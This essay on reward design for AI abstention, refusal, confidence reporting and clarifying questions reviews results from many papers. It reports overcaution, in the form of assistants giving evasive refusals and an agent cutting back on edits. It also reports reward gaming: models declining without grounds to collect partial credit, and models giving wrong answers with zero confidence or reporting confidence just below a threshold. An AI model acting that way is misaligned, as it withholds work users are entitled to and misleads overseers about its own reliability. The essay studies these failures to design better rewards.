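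On a solvable question, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1. On an unsolvable question, an answer scores 0, a bare "I don't know" scores 0.3, and an "I don't know" that correctly identifies the missing information scores 1. Any response can also gain a point for correct formatting, which doesn't affect the choice between answering and declining.

If the model knows that a question is solvable, it should always attempt it, even with no chance of success, because a wrong answer scores higher than an abstention. This reward therefore teaches a model to recognise defective questions, not to admit ignorance. Suppose the model thinks a question is unsolvable with probability u, and would succeed 80% of the time if it is solvable. Abstaining then has a higher expected reward than answering when u is above 64% if the model can correctly explain what is missing,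 or above 86% if it can't. It seems right to require stronger suspicion from a model that can't name the problem.

The penalty on solvable questions does most of the work against needless abstention. These are results for a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Reward for "I don't know" on a solvable question | Solvable questions answered correctly | Solvable questions declined | Unsolvable questions declined |
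|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Learning to abstain lowered the accuracy of Liang and colleagues' model on solvable questions by about ten points, compared with a version trained without any unsolvable questions. That version got 67.5% right and declined only 0.5%, while the model trained to abstain declined one in five even at the full penalty. Liang and colleagues say that their model preserves its performance on solvable questions, and it does compared with the untrained model, which got 48.8% right.

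The partial credit of 0.3 is the obvious part of the reward to exploit, because a model can earn it by declining without a correct explanation. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning that introduces explanations, the model declined 65.1% of unsolvable questions but gave a correct explanation for only 8.5%. It had learned to decline without understanding the problem. A fluent but wrong explanation might also earn the full reward, because a small verifier model checks explanations against a single reference. The researchers chose a strict verifier to limit this.

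The larger obstacle is that somebody has to label each training question as solvable or not and supply whatever information is missing. That is feasible for maths problems where an editor has removed a condition, but requests from real users come without labels.

### What carries over to live requests

These designs depend heavily on laboratory conditions that Composer's live training lacks. *TIAR* computes a success rate from groups of tries, which live requests don't provide. A team could estimate the rate from simulated tasks that resemble the request, but the estimate would be rough and the simulation would not include the user.

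The correction for the overall rate transfers most easily, because a team can measure the share of turns without an edit in live traffic. If that share rose well above the expected level, the reward for such turns would fall automatically. This would have worked against the decline in edits that Cursor's staff had to spot by monitoring. But the team would need to revise the expected level regularly. Otherwise, a week in which many users ask for plans and explanations would look like a collapse in editing, and the correction would push the agent to make edits that nobody wanted.

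### Evasive assistants

The same problem arises with refusals of harmful requests. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier assistant that Anthropic had trained with human ratings. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and once a user had said something objectionable, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to the raters, whom Anthropic had asked to choose the more harmless of two responses. A stock reply such as "I can't answer that" contains nothing harmful, so it tended to win, much as Composer's questions contained no code to mark down.

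Bai and colleagues' remedy was to train the assistant to explain its refusals. A model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful responses, following written principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. In the reinforcement learning stage, a model compared pairs of responses under the same kind of principles. The researchers used these comparisons, together with human ratings of helpfulness, to train a separate model that supplied the reward. They report that the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive" and that crowdworkers judged it less harmful than the assistant trained on human ratings.

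For this comparison, Bai and colleagues added a sentence to the workers' instructions telling them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Evasiveness had helped responses win under the earlier instructions. Under the new ones, the older type of assistant scored worse on harmlessness late in its training, probably because it was becoming more evasive.

Explanations can become formulaic too. With too much training, the new assistant was sometimes overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory responses seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading examples.

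### Scoring the output instead of the refusal

OpenAI later changed the reward itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training a model to judge whether a request is acceptable makes its response depend on how the request is worded. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally phrased technical question about igniting a firework compound, but refused when the user asked for the same details in more suspicious-sounding terms.

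In safe-completion training, one grader gives the model's response a safety score s between 0 and 1, based on a written policy, and another gives it a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. The reward is h × s. A seriously unsafe response gets 0 however useful it is, and a safe but unhelpful refusal gets close to 0. Explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative count as helpful, so the model can still get a good reward when it should not answer.

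Suppose a full answer would be perfectly helpful but has a 20% chance of being a severe violation, which earns 0. If it is safe it earns 1, so it earns 0.8 on average. A refusal that offers useful alternatives might have a helpfulness of 0.5 and so earn 0.5, while a bare refusal might earn 0.05. The full answer earns more on average whenever its chance of being safe exceeds the helpfulness of the refusal, so even a 10% chance of being safe would be enough to beat the bare refusal.

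This uncomfortable property arises because the lowest possible reward is 0. In practice, the model has other options. For example, a general answer without dangerous detail might earn 0.7 with near certainty, which beats both the gamble and the bare refusal. The design relies on such responses existing and on the helpfulness grader scoring them highly. It could fail if the grader rewards a long list of offers that don't really help the person asking.

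Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, average helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a 1-to-4 scale. Part of that rise follows from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores at least 2.

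Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, provide a better check. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, had a similar lead over o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

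GPT-5's unsafe responses were also less harmful than o3's. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. All these figures come from OpenAI.

The more recent *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing when the model refuses. This avoids the gamble above, because a poor refusal no longer pushes the model towards answering, but it also leaves any needless refusals in place.

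### When declining should stay cheap

There is a good case for letting a model decline without penalty when mistakes are serious. Wei and colleagues argue that in law and medicine, a model that answers fewer questions but reliably abstains when unsure deserves more trust than a more accurate one that often makes things up. Bai and colleagues concede in a footnote that evasiveness could be a virtue in some contexts. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should also disengage when a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed.

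Suppose a wrong drug dose does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, so a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 19. The model should then answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. If it is 80% likely to be right, answering loses 3 points on average, and it should leave the question to a pharmacist. Yet the reward designs in *TIAR* and by Liang and colleagues would both penalise it for declining, because they treat abstaining on a question it usually gets right as a fault. That penalty is reasonable for trivia and for edits that a programmer can undo, but not for drug doses.

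Requiring an explanation with every refusal also has a drawback. On unsolvable questions, the model trained by Liang and colleagues gave a wrong explanation in about 19% of its refusals. A patient who goes looking for the wrong information because of such an explanation may be worse off than one who gets a plain refusal.

The defence depends on the user being able to get an answer elsewhere. For someone who can't reach a pharmacist, getting no answer is also harmful, so the threshold should be lower. A penalty of 19 also makes training difficult, because most models' average success rate is far below the 95% threshold it sets, and such models tend to stop answering altogether. Starting with a milder penalty and raising it later might help, if the model can become accurate enough. Otherwise the developer can leave abstention out of the reward, have the model answer every question and state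 its confidence, and withhold answers whose stated confidence is below 95%.

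## Making the model always attempt and deciding afterwards what to show

A model that has to answer every question during training cannot learn to stop answering. Che and colleagues therefore take abstention out of training. Their model answers each question and reports its confidence as a probability that the answer is right, and training scores both. Abstention returns only after training, when the deployed system hides any answer whose reported confidence falls below the answering threshold. With an error penalty of 4.5, the threshold is 82%, so a user would see an answer reported at 90% but get "I don't know" in place of one reported at 60%.

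The error penalty then affects only this final rule, which a developer can change without retraining the model. A trivia app could show everything above 50%, and a medical service could run the same model with a threshold of 95%.

### Scoring a confidence report

A reward for right answers alone gives the model no reason to report its confidence accurately. Che and colleagues add the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging probability forecasts. If the model reports confidence c, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

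1 − (y − c)².

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it reports 70%, it scores 0.91 when right and 0.51 when wrong, an average of 0.79. If it reports 90%, it scores 0.99 when right but 0.19 when wrong, and the average drops to 0.75. If it reports 50%, it scores 0.75 either way.

If q is the true chance of being right, the average reward is

1 − q(1 − q) − (q − c)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when c equals q and penalises the model otherwise. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

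Training pushes the report in proportion to 2(q − c). This push weakens only as the report approaches the truth, unlike the push towards answering under an error penalty.

### Why accuracy needs its own reward

Used alone, the Brier score can reward a model for giving worse answers. If the model accurately reports its probability q of being right, its average reward is 1 − q(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 50% and rises to 1 as q approaches 0% or 100%. A model that gets a hard question right 40% of the time, and reports 40%, averages 0.76. If it gave an answer that was certain to be wrong and reported 0%, it would receive 1. Whenever q is below 50%, even a slight drop in accuracy raises the average reward, as long as the model lowers its reported confidence to match.

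Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the same criticism of earlier methods that trained models only for calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. They warn that models trained this way, especially larger ones, may learn to give wrong answers with zero confidence.

The remedy is to add a reward for right answers. The table shows the average reward for an accurate report when a right answer earns 0, 1 or 2 extra points.

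| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Plus 1 for a right answer | Plus 2 for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

If a right answer earns α extra points, the average reward rises with q at a rate of α − 1 + 2q. Che and colleagues require α to be above 1, which keeps this rate positive for every q, and they use 2 in their experiments. If α were 1, the rate would be 2q, which approaches zero as q does.

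Damani and colleagues use a weight of 1. They prove that under their reward, the best policy gives the answer most likely to be right and accurately reports how likely that is. This matches the table, where the middle column rises from top to bottom. But a model that almost never succeeds may take a long time to reach that policy. Raising its success rate from 1% to 2% adds 0.0003 to the average reward with a weight of 1, and 0.0103 with a weight of 2. A weight above 1 looks like a precaution with little downside for very hard tasks, although the models Damani and colleagues trained learned well without it.

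Replacing the Brier score with another proper score can undo the remedy. Damani and colleagues give the logarithmic score as an example, because it sets no limit on the loss for a confident error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point plus the logarithmic score, and a wrong answer earns the logarithmic score alone. An answer that is 50% likely to be right then averages −0.19 if the model reports its confidence accurately, which is less than the 0 it would get for an answer that is certain to be wrong and reported at 0% confidence.

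### Results on questions and maths problems

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way on the same mix of hard and easy questions that had made it stop answering under an error penalty. Since the model now always answers, coverage means the share of questions on which its reported confidence is above the 82% threshold. They measured coverage on questions the model could answer correctly more than 90% of the time, so it should ideally be close to 1.

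Coverage rose from 0.47 to 0.78–0.81 across three runs, and accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with coverage of 0.98 and accuracy of 0.94. Under the error penalty, the smaller model had almost stopped answering such questions.

This is good evidence that the design avoids the collapse, but weaker evidence that the models report lower confidence when they are wrong. The smaller model's average squared error, (y − c)², fell from 0.27 to 0.22. But the model was right 68.5% of the time by the end, so it would also have averaged 0.22 by reporting 68.5% confidence on every question. The same calculation for the larger model gives 0.055, against a measured 0.052. If the accuracy and error figures cover the same questions, most of the improvement could come from the models getting more answers right.

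Damani and colleagues compared their reward with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one model on maths problems and another on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the HotpotQA model often lacked information it needed. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence.

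| Test questions | Reward in training | Right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Maths | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Maths | With Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 |
| Six unfamiliar sets (HotpotQA models) | Right or wrong | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Six unfamiliar sets (HotpotQA models) | With Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 |

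The Brier term barely reduced accuracy and made the model's reported confidence far better calibrated. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error of 0.21 is still large, and Damani and colleagues note that a model may assign high confidence to several contradictory answers.

Low calibration error isn't enough to make a filter useful. A model that reported 62% confidence on every HotpotQA question would have almost no calibration error, but any threshold would show either all of its answers or none. A better measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher reported confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Uninformative reports score 0.5. On HotpotQA, AUROC rose from 0.50 with the ordinary reward to 0.69 with the Brier term. A filter based on the confidence reports of the model trained with the Brier term would hide many wrong answers, but also a fair number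 of right ones.

### What stated confidence measures

Che and colleagues read their model's confidence from its internal state with a linear probe, a simple formula trained alongside the model. The probe used the state produced by the question, so the reported confidence could reflect how hard the question was but not whether a particular answer contained a mistake. They consider this way of measuring confidence the main limit on their results, and they did not test having the model write its confidence in words.

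Damani and colleagues fill part of this gap by training written confidence. Their model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and then writes its confidence as a number. The theory is less reassuring when confidence is produced as text, because a high number that the model has almost stopped writing gets little reinforcement, just like an answer it has almost stopped giving. Che and colleagues expect this to be harmless in practice, because language models usually start out overconfident.

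Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model then saw its own answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

Kumaran also calculated confidence from the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers. In the four models that did not reason before answering, this measure predicted correctness about as well as it predicted the later choice. Its AUROC for correctness was 0.62–0.80, compared with 0.51–0.68 for stated confidence. It had no consistent advantage over stated confidence in the models that reasoned first, where the final answer token reflects little of the uncertainty.

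A display filter that uses a threshold on stated confidence may therefore mostly hide the answers a model was already inclined to withhold. If earlier training had made the model too cautious, the filter would bring that caution back.

The objection applies most strongly to asking an existing model how confident it is and trusting the number it gives. Kumaran did not train models with a Brier score, and suggests that current training may reward expressions of confidence without tying them closely to correctness. The rise in AUROC on HotpotQA indicates that scoring a model's reported confidence during training can tie it more closely to correctness. Repeating Kumaran's comparison on a model trained with a Brier score would be a useful test, but nobody has done it yet.

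### Filtering a coding tool's drafts

GitHub Copilot's early filter calculated its score before the extension sent any request to the main model, according to *copilot internals*, Parth Thakkar's analysis of the extension's code. If the score was below 15%, the extension sent no request, so there was no draft to hide. The filter is a common example of this approach, but it differs from the design above in this respect. Copilot did not apply it when a programmer opened a separate panel to ask for suggestions, which makes sense, since someone who asks wants an attempt.

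GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* later announced better filtering of prompts and suggestions and credited it with a 6% relative rise in the acceptance rate, though a filter can raise that rate simply by showing fewer suggestions.

Google has tested a filter on finished bug fixes. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that repairs bugs in an isolated copy of the company's code. A language model reads the bug report, and if it predicts that the agent can fix the bug, the agent writes a patch. The system then runs tests, and another model judges the patch against a description of what a correct fix should do.

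On 174 bugs reported by people, 11% of single attempts succeeded without filtering. The first filter left 39 bugs, with a success rate of about 21%. Adding the strictest patch filter raised the rate to 53% but left only 12 bugs with a patch to show. Used alone, that patch filter lowered the chance that a developer would see a working patch from a given attempt by 7 percentage points, which suggests that it hid at least half of the working patches. The agent gets no reward for abstaining, so even a filter this strict doesn't teach it to stop writing patches.

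Google's system uses separate judgements because a coding agent can be a poor judge of its own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks, then asked a fresh agent built on the same model to estimate the chance that each patch was correct.

| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate | AUROC after the work | AUROC before the work |
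|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Under this standard review, 72% of the failing patches received an estimate of at least 70%. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced that share to 45%. Statistically rescaling the estimates removed nearly all of GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error, but it keeps the patches in the same order, so it can't help a filter separate good patches from bad ones.

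Kaddour and colleagues only prompted these models for estimates and did not train them with a confidence reward, and newer models may judge their work better. Still, the results on factual questions are weak evidence that Che and colleagues' method would work for long coding tasks, and nobody has published a test of it on such tasks.

### Actions that a filter cannot take back

Hiding a draft works only if producing it changes nothing that matters. An edit in a separate copy of a project can be hidden safely because the software can delete the copy. A command that sends an email, publishes a package or deletes customer records takes effect at once, so hiding it afterwards would only conceal the damage from the user.

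For such commands, the software has to apply the threshold before the action. The agent can propose the command and report its confidence, and the software can then run it, ask for approval or stop. The agent has to estimate that confidence before seeing the result. The coding experiment is somewhat encouraging. For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished patch did, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

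Blocking a command can also end the attempt early. If an agent needs to migrate a live database before it can test the rest of its change, blocking the migration prevents a complete attempt. A simulated database would let training continue, but success there may not carry over to the real one.

### Paying for drafts and learning from hidden ones

Drafts cost money even if nobody sees them. On HotpotQA, the model trained by Damani and colleagues averaged 249 tokens per answer, against 92 for the model trained with the ordinary reward. Leaving out the written analysis of uncertainty cut this to 113 tokens, with a calibration error of 0.09. For coding agents, Kaddour and colleagues put the cost of a standard patch review at $0.23 and a search for bugs at $0.52, on top of the cost of writing the patch.

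*When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) proposes a way to avoid some of this computation. A first model looks only at the programmer's code and, when it can do so reliably, decides whether to show a suggestion. The system generates a draft only in the remaining cases, and a second model uses the code and the draft to decide. Skipping the draft saves the most computation on tasks that look hopeless, but it also leaves no draft for checking whether the prediction was right.

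Training on live use has a similar problem, because users can't accept or reject a draft they never see. If the training software didn't score hidden drafts, a model could still avoid losing points on hard tasks by reporting a confidence just below the threshold.

A simulation by Che and colleagues shows how a related gap in scoring distorts reported confidence. They gave every reported confidence below 75% the same score, which removed the training signal in that range. In one setting the reported confidence settled at 74.99%, and the deployed system never did better than it did with the full Brier score.

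A team can keep the signal from hidden drafts by running the project's tests on every draft, though this misses faults the tests don't cover. The team could also show users a small random share of low-confidence drafts and give each one more weight in training. If it showed one in fifty, each would have to count fifty times, which would make the estimates noisy. Some users would also receive edits that the system had predicted would fail.

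## Setting the reward for clarifying questions

A refusal ends the attempt, but a clarifying question can lead to a better one. A user who asks for an export button may want a spreadsheet or a PDF, and can say which in one word. The reward for asking should therefore depend on how much the user's answer improves the next edit, rather than being fixed for all abstentions.

### When a question is worth its cost

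Suppose an accepted edit has a reward of 1 and a rejected one has a reward of −1, so an edit with probability p of being accepted averages 2p − 1. If the user's answer to a question would raise that probability to q, the gain from asking is 2(q − p). Asking is worthwhile when this gain exceeds c, the burden on the user of reading the question, replying and waiting.

| Request | Success now | Success after asking | Average for editing now | Average for asking, then editing | Gain |
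|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50% | 90% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Clear | 85% | 90% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hard, nothing to add | 45% | 45% | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

If a question makes the user 0.2 worse off, the model should ask about the ambiguous request and edit the clear one without asking. In the bottom row, the user has already described a difficult bug in full, so a question cannot help. Openly declining that task may be better than trying it, depending on how much doing nothing harms the user. But a reward that scores only edits still favours asking, because a question gets 0 and editing gets −0.1.

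The gain from asking a question depends on whether the answer would change the outcome, which isn't the same as how unsure the model is. A model may have no idea what the user wants to call the exported file, but if the user can rename it in a second, the answer is worth almost nothing.

People follow this rule loosely. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When the list was long, participants asked about the customer's tastes more often if they did not already know them. When it was short, they tended to recite the whole list. In a second experiment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask before carrying out an instruction. Any uncertainty about what the speaker meant raised the rating by about 20 points, and further uncertainty added nothing. Making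 mistakes more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door instead of opening the wrong cabinet, added only about 4 points. The situations were imagined, so the results are weak evidence of what people do at work.

### Which edits count towards a question

A question and the edit it leads to come in different turns, so the training software needs a rule for whether the later edit's reward counts towards the question. The table shows the reward a question gets on the same three requests under different rules.

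| Request | Editing now | Question, later edit ignored | Question, later edit counted, asking free | Question, later edit counted, asking costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Clear | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Hard, nothing to add | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

If the software ignores the later edit, the model has no reason to ask about the ambiguous request, because both choices earn 0. Its only reason to ask is to avoid a likely loss, as with the hard request. This fits what Jackson and colleagues report of Composer, although Cursor has not said how it credits edits made after a question.

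If the reward counts the later edit and doesn't penalise asking, a question never earns less than an immediate edit. The model then does best by asking whenever the answer would help at all, so it would interrupt the user whose request is clear for an improvement of five percentage points. Only the last column gives the right choice in every row.

An explicit penalty for each question avoids a flaw of discounting, which shrinks later losses as well as later gains. Many training setups already discount later rewards by multiplying them by a number below 1, and this can also discourage unnecessary questions. With a discount of 0.8, asking about the clear request earns 0.64, less than the 0.7 for editing, as it should. But on the hard request, the later −0.1 becomes −0.08, so the model gains by putting off a probable failure.

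A model can still learn slowly when the total reward for each conversation is correct, because GRPO normally gives every token in a conversation the same advantage. A pointless question followed by a lucky edit therefore gets as much credit as a question that made the edit possible.

### Labelling a question by the next turn

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that ordinary human ratings teach chat assistants to ask too few questions. Raters compare possible next replies, and a complete answer based on a guess can look better than a question that doesn't yet help the user. Scoring one turn at a time can therefore lead to too few questions if the score rewards finished answers, or too many if it only penalises bad ones.

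Their remedy is to label a clarifying question only after the user has replied and the model has answered. They used factual questions to which human annotators had given several acceptable answers, and simulated one user for each answer. Each simulated user replied to the model's clarifying question, the model then answered, and the researchers checked whether that user got the expected answer. If a direct answer would satisfy half the users and a clarifying question would lead to the right answer for all of them, they prefer the clarifying question. If the two do equally well, they prefer the direct answer, which amounts to a very small penalty for asking.

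They tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using F1, a score that combines how many of the expected answers a system finds with how many of its answers are right. Training on next-turn labels gave F1 scores of 32.8 to 36.5, about 5 points higher than training on scores from a model of ordinary single-turn ratings. These systems always asked a question. A version that could choose whether to ask did so about 56–61% of the time and scored 24.3 to 29.1. With the Llama 2 model, the trained choice scored 24.3, while asking at random at the same rate scored 23.4. The labels evidently taught the models much more about what to ask than about when to ask.

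Asking also helped on questions that were not ambiguous, where Llama 2 scored 38.3, against 25.4 for a version that answered directly. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarification can help a model find correct answers in general. But part of the gain may come from hints in the simulated users' replies. These users knew the target answer, and the researchers threw out only the replies that contained it. A real person who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, so these labels may overvalue asking.

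### Scoring the question itself

A designer can also score a question directly, without waiting to see whether the task succeeds. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on booking conversations written to contain ambiguities. They rewarded the model for marking its reasoning and its question in the required format, and for a judge model's rating of the question on qualities such as relevance and clarity. The reward did not depend on completing the booking, but the share of tasks completed still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8.

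The method worked because the training conversations needed questions. A well-phrased question would earn a good rating even if the request were already clear. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not penalise needless questions, and that in other settings a model might learn to ask long or repetitive ones.

*When and What to Ask* (2026) favours asking more strongly. All its training requests have details removed or altered, and a model that answers before the last turn loses 2 points. A question that targets none of the missing details loses only 0.8, and one that targets at least one earns 0.8 to 1. Even an aimless question therefore scores better than an immediate answer, which would be a poor incentive for a product whose users mostly make clear requests. On the last turn, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and a further question loses 2, so the model can't keep asking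 indefinitely. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) is more cautious and gives credit for the interaction only when the final answer is right.

### Paying for information

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) rewards a question by how much the reply helps. Its method, CIGAsk, uses a frozen copy of the model to calculate the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the ratio is 4 and the reward is about 0.42. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the reward is zero.

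In one example, a user asked about a tax figure in a table that covered both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked for "more context", got no useful information and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and found the right figure.

This reward applies only to questions the model has asked, so Li and colleagues add a bonus for deciding well whether to ask. On an ambiguous request, the model earns 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. On a clear one, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets 0 for answering directly. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables and text.

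| Rewards in addition to the final answer's score | F1 | Asked on ambiguous requests | Asked on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and bonus | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Information only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The payoff table alone does not predict the result in the bottom row. The model seldom asked, although asking almost every time would have been the best policy, since the question received credit for the final answer and carried no penalty. This was probably because the model had never asked in tests before reinforcement learning, and training can reinforce only what a model already tries.

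The full reward also raised the rate of needless questions. Only about 16% of requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so if a model asks on 26% of the clear ones, roughly three in five of its questions are needless. The rate may have risen partly because the information reward can reach 0.6, while the penalty for asking on a clear request is 0.3. (The software rescales the two rewards separately, so the raw numbers are only a guide.) A 9-billion-parameter model built on Gemma did much better under the same rewards, asking on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

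Freezing the copy matters because when the model in training scored its own questions, F1 fell to 0.607 and it asked on only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. *InfoPO* (2026) raises another concern about information rewards. Its reward depends on how much a reply changes what the agent is likely to do next, so a vague "could you tell me more?" might score well just by drawing out a long reply. CIGAsk is less exposed to this because the reply has to make the correct answer more probable. But CIGAsk needs a known correct answer and an ambiguity label for every training request, and live coding requests have neither.

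### Asking what the user can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, developed CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that only asks questions, for use with a separate coding agent. They considered rewarding it for the agent's success but found this too expensive, since scoring each set of questions would mean running the agent for up to 30 steps. Success would also not show which question had helped. They used four cheaper checks instead, each of which a judge model scores:

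1. The request doesn't already contain the answer.
2. The question is specific to this request and does not repeat another one.
3. The user could answer it, which the judge checks against a complete version of the request.
4. The answer would supply a kind of information that matters for success.

A set of questions that fails one check earns nothing from the later checks, and the final reward is the average of the four scores. The order matters because a question already answered in the request is very easy to answer, so it would otherwise score well on the third check.

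To set the weights for the last check, Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed different kinds of information from real bug reports and measured how often an agent still fixed the bug. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure seemed to matter most, though the ranking is uncertain. Questions that users can answer tend to ask for something they can see or copy, such as a record of the error. A question about the order in which the software runs its components might help the agent more, but most people who report bugs couldn't answer it.

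They then tested the questions on 250 bug reports with information removed, using the same coding agent each time.

| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI trained without the third check | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI trained without the fourth check | 32.0% | 2.2 |
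| Complete report, no questions | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5's success rate while asking 41% fewer questions; its lead of 1.2 points amounts to three bugs. Each of its questions raised the success rate by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5's. CLARITI's questions are therefore worth asking if the burden of answering each one is less than about a twentieth of the value of a fixed bug. This threshold is an average, and later questions probably add less than earlier ones.

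Many of CLARITI's questions were still wasted, because only about 37% had an answer in the complete report. On one report it asked nothing, while GPT-5's questions were all unanswerable and GPT-5 nano's were all redundant. The scores are averages over the questions asked, so a designer who copies this method has to decide what score to give when a model asks no questions.

The division of labour also protects against degenerate abstention. CLARITI makes no edits, so it can't use a question to avoid a risky one, and the coding agent always attempts the task after one round of questions.

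### A budget for questions

It is hard to know in advance how large the penalty for asking a question should be. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, have the training software adjust it. The designer sets a limit on the average number of questions per task, and the software applies a penalty for each question. After every batch of 32 conversations, it changes the penalty by 0.1 times the difference between the average and the limit. If the model averages 1.25 questions against a limit of 0.75, the penalty rises by 0.05. If the average is below the limit, the penalty falls, but never below zero. The method is called PPO-Lagrangian, after PPO, a common policy gradient method, and the Lagrangian technique of turning a limit into a penalty.

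The only reward is the share of hidden tests that the final code passes, so a question earns credit through the code it leads to. The simulated user counts each separate request for information, so "What is X and what is Y?" counts as two. A limit on turns would instead let the model pack five questions into one message.

Rajput and Vogelstein trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on short programming tasks with specifications altered to be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They tested it on 417 other tasks of this kind.

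| Budget | Questions per task | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5, two runs | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75, two runs | 0.72 and 0.78 | 74.8% and 76.1% |
| 1.0, two runs | 0.86 and 1.07 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

With a budget of 0.75, the model passed 5.8 to 7.1 percentage points more of the tests than before training, while asking fewer questions. Budgets above 1.0 brought no further gain, and the penalty for asking stayed near zero. Models trained with budgets of 0 and 0.25 did worse than the untrained model. This suggests suppressing questions is harmful, but the evidence is thin because the model with a budget of 0 never stopped asking questions and the model with a budget of 0.25 asked 0.42 per task in the test.

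Much of the improvement came from better code. With a budget of 1.0, the share of tests passed rose from 73.7% to 81.1% on tasks where the model asked nothing, and runs with budgets too loose to have an effect also improved. The questions seem to have improved too. One specification broke off after "return the sum of squared". The untrained model asked what to do with an empty list, learned nothing and submitted only 0. A trained model asked what the task was and then solved it.

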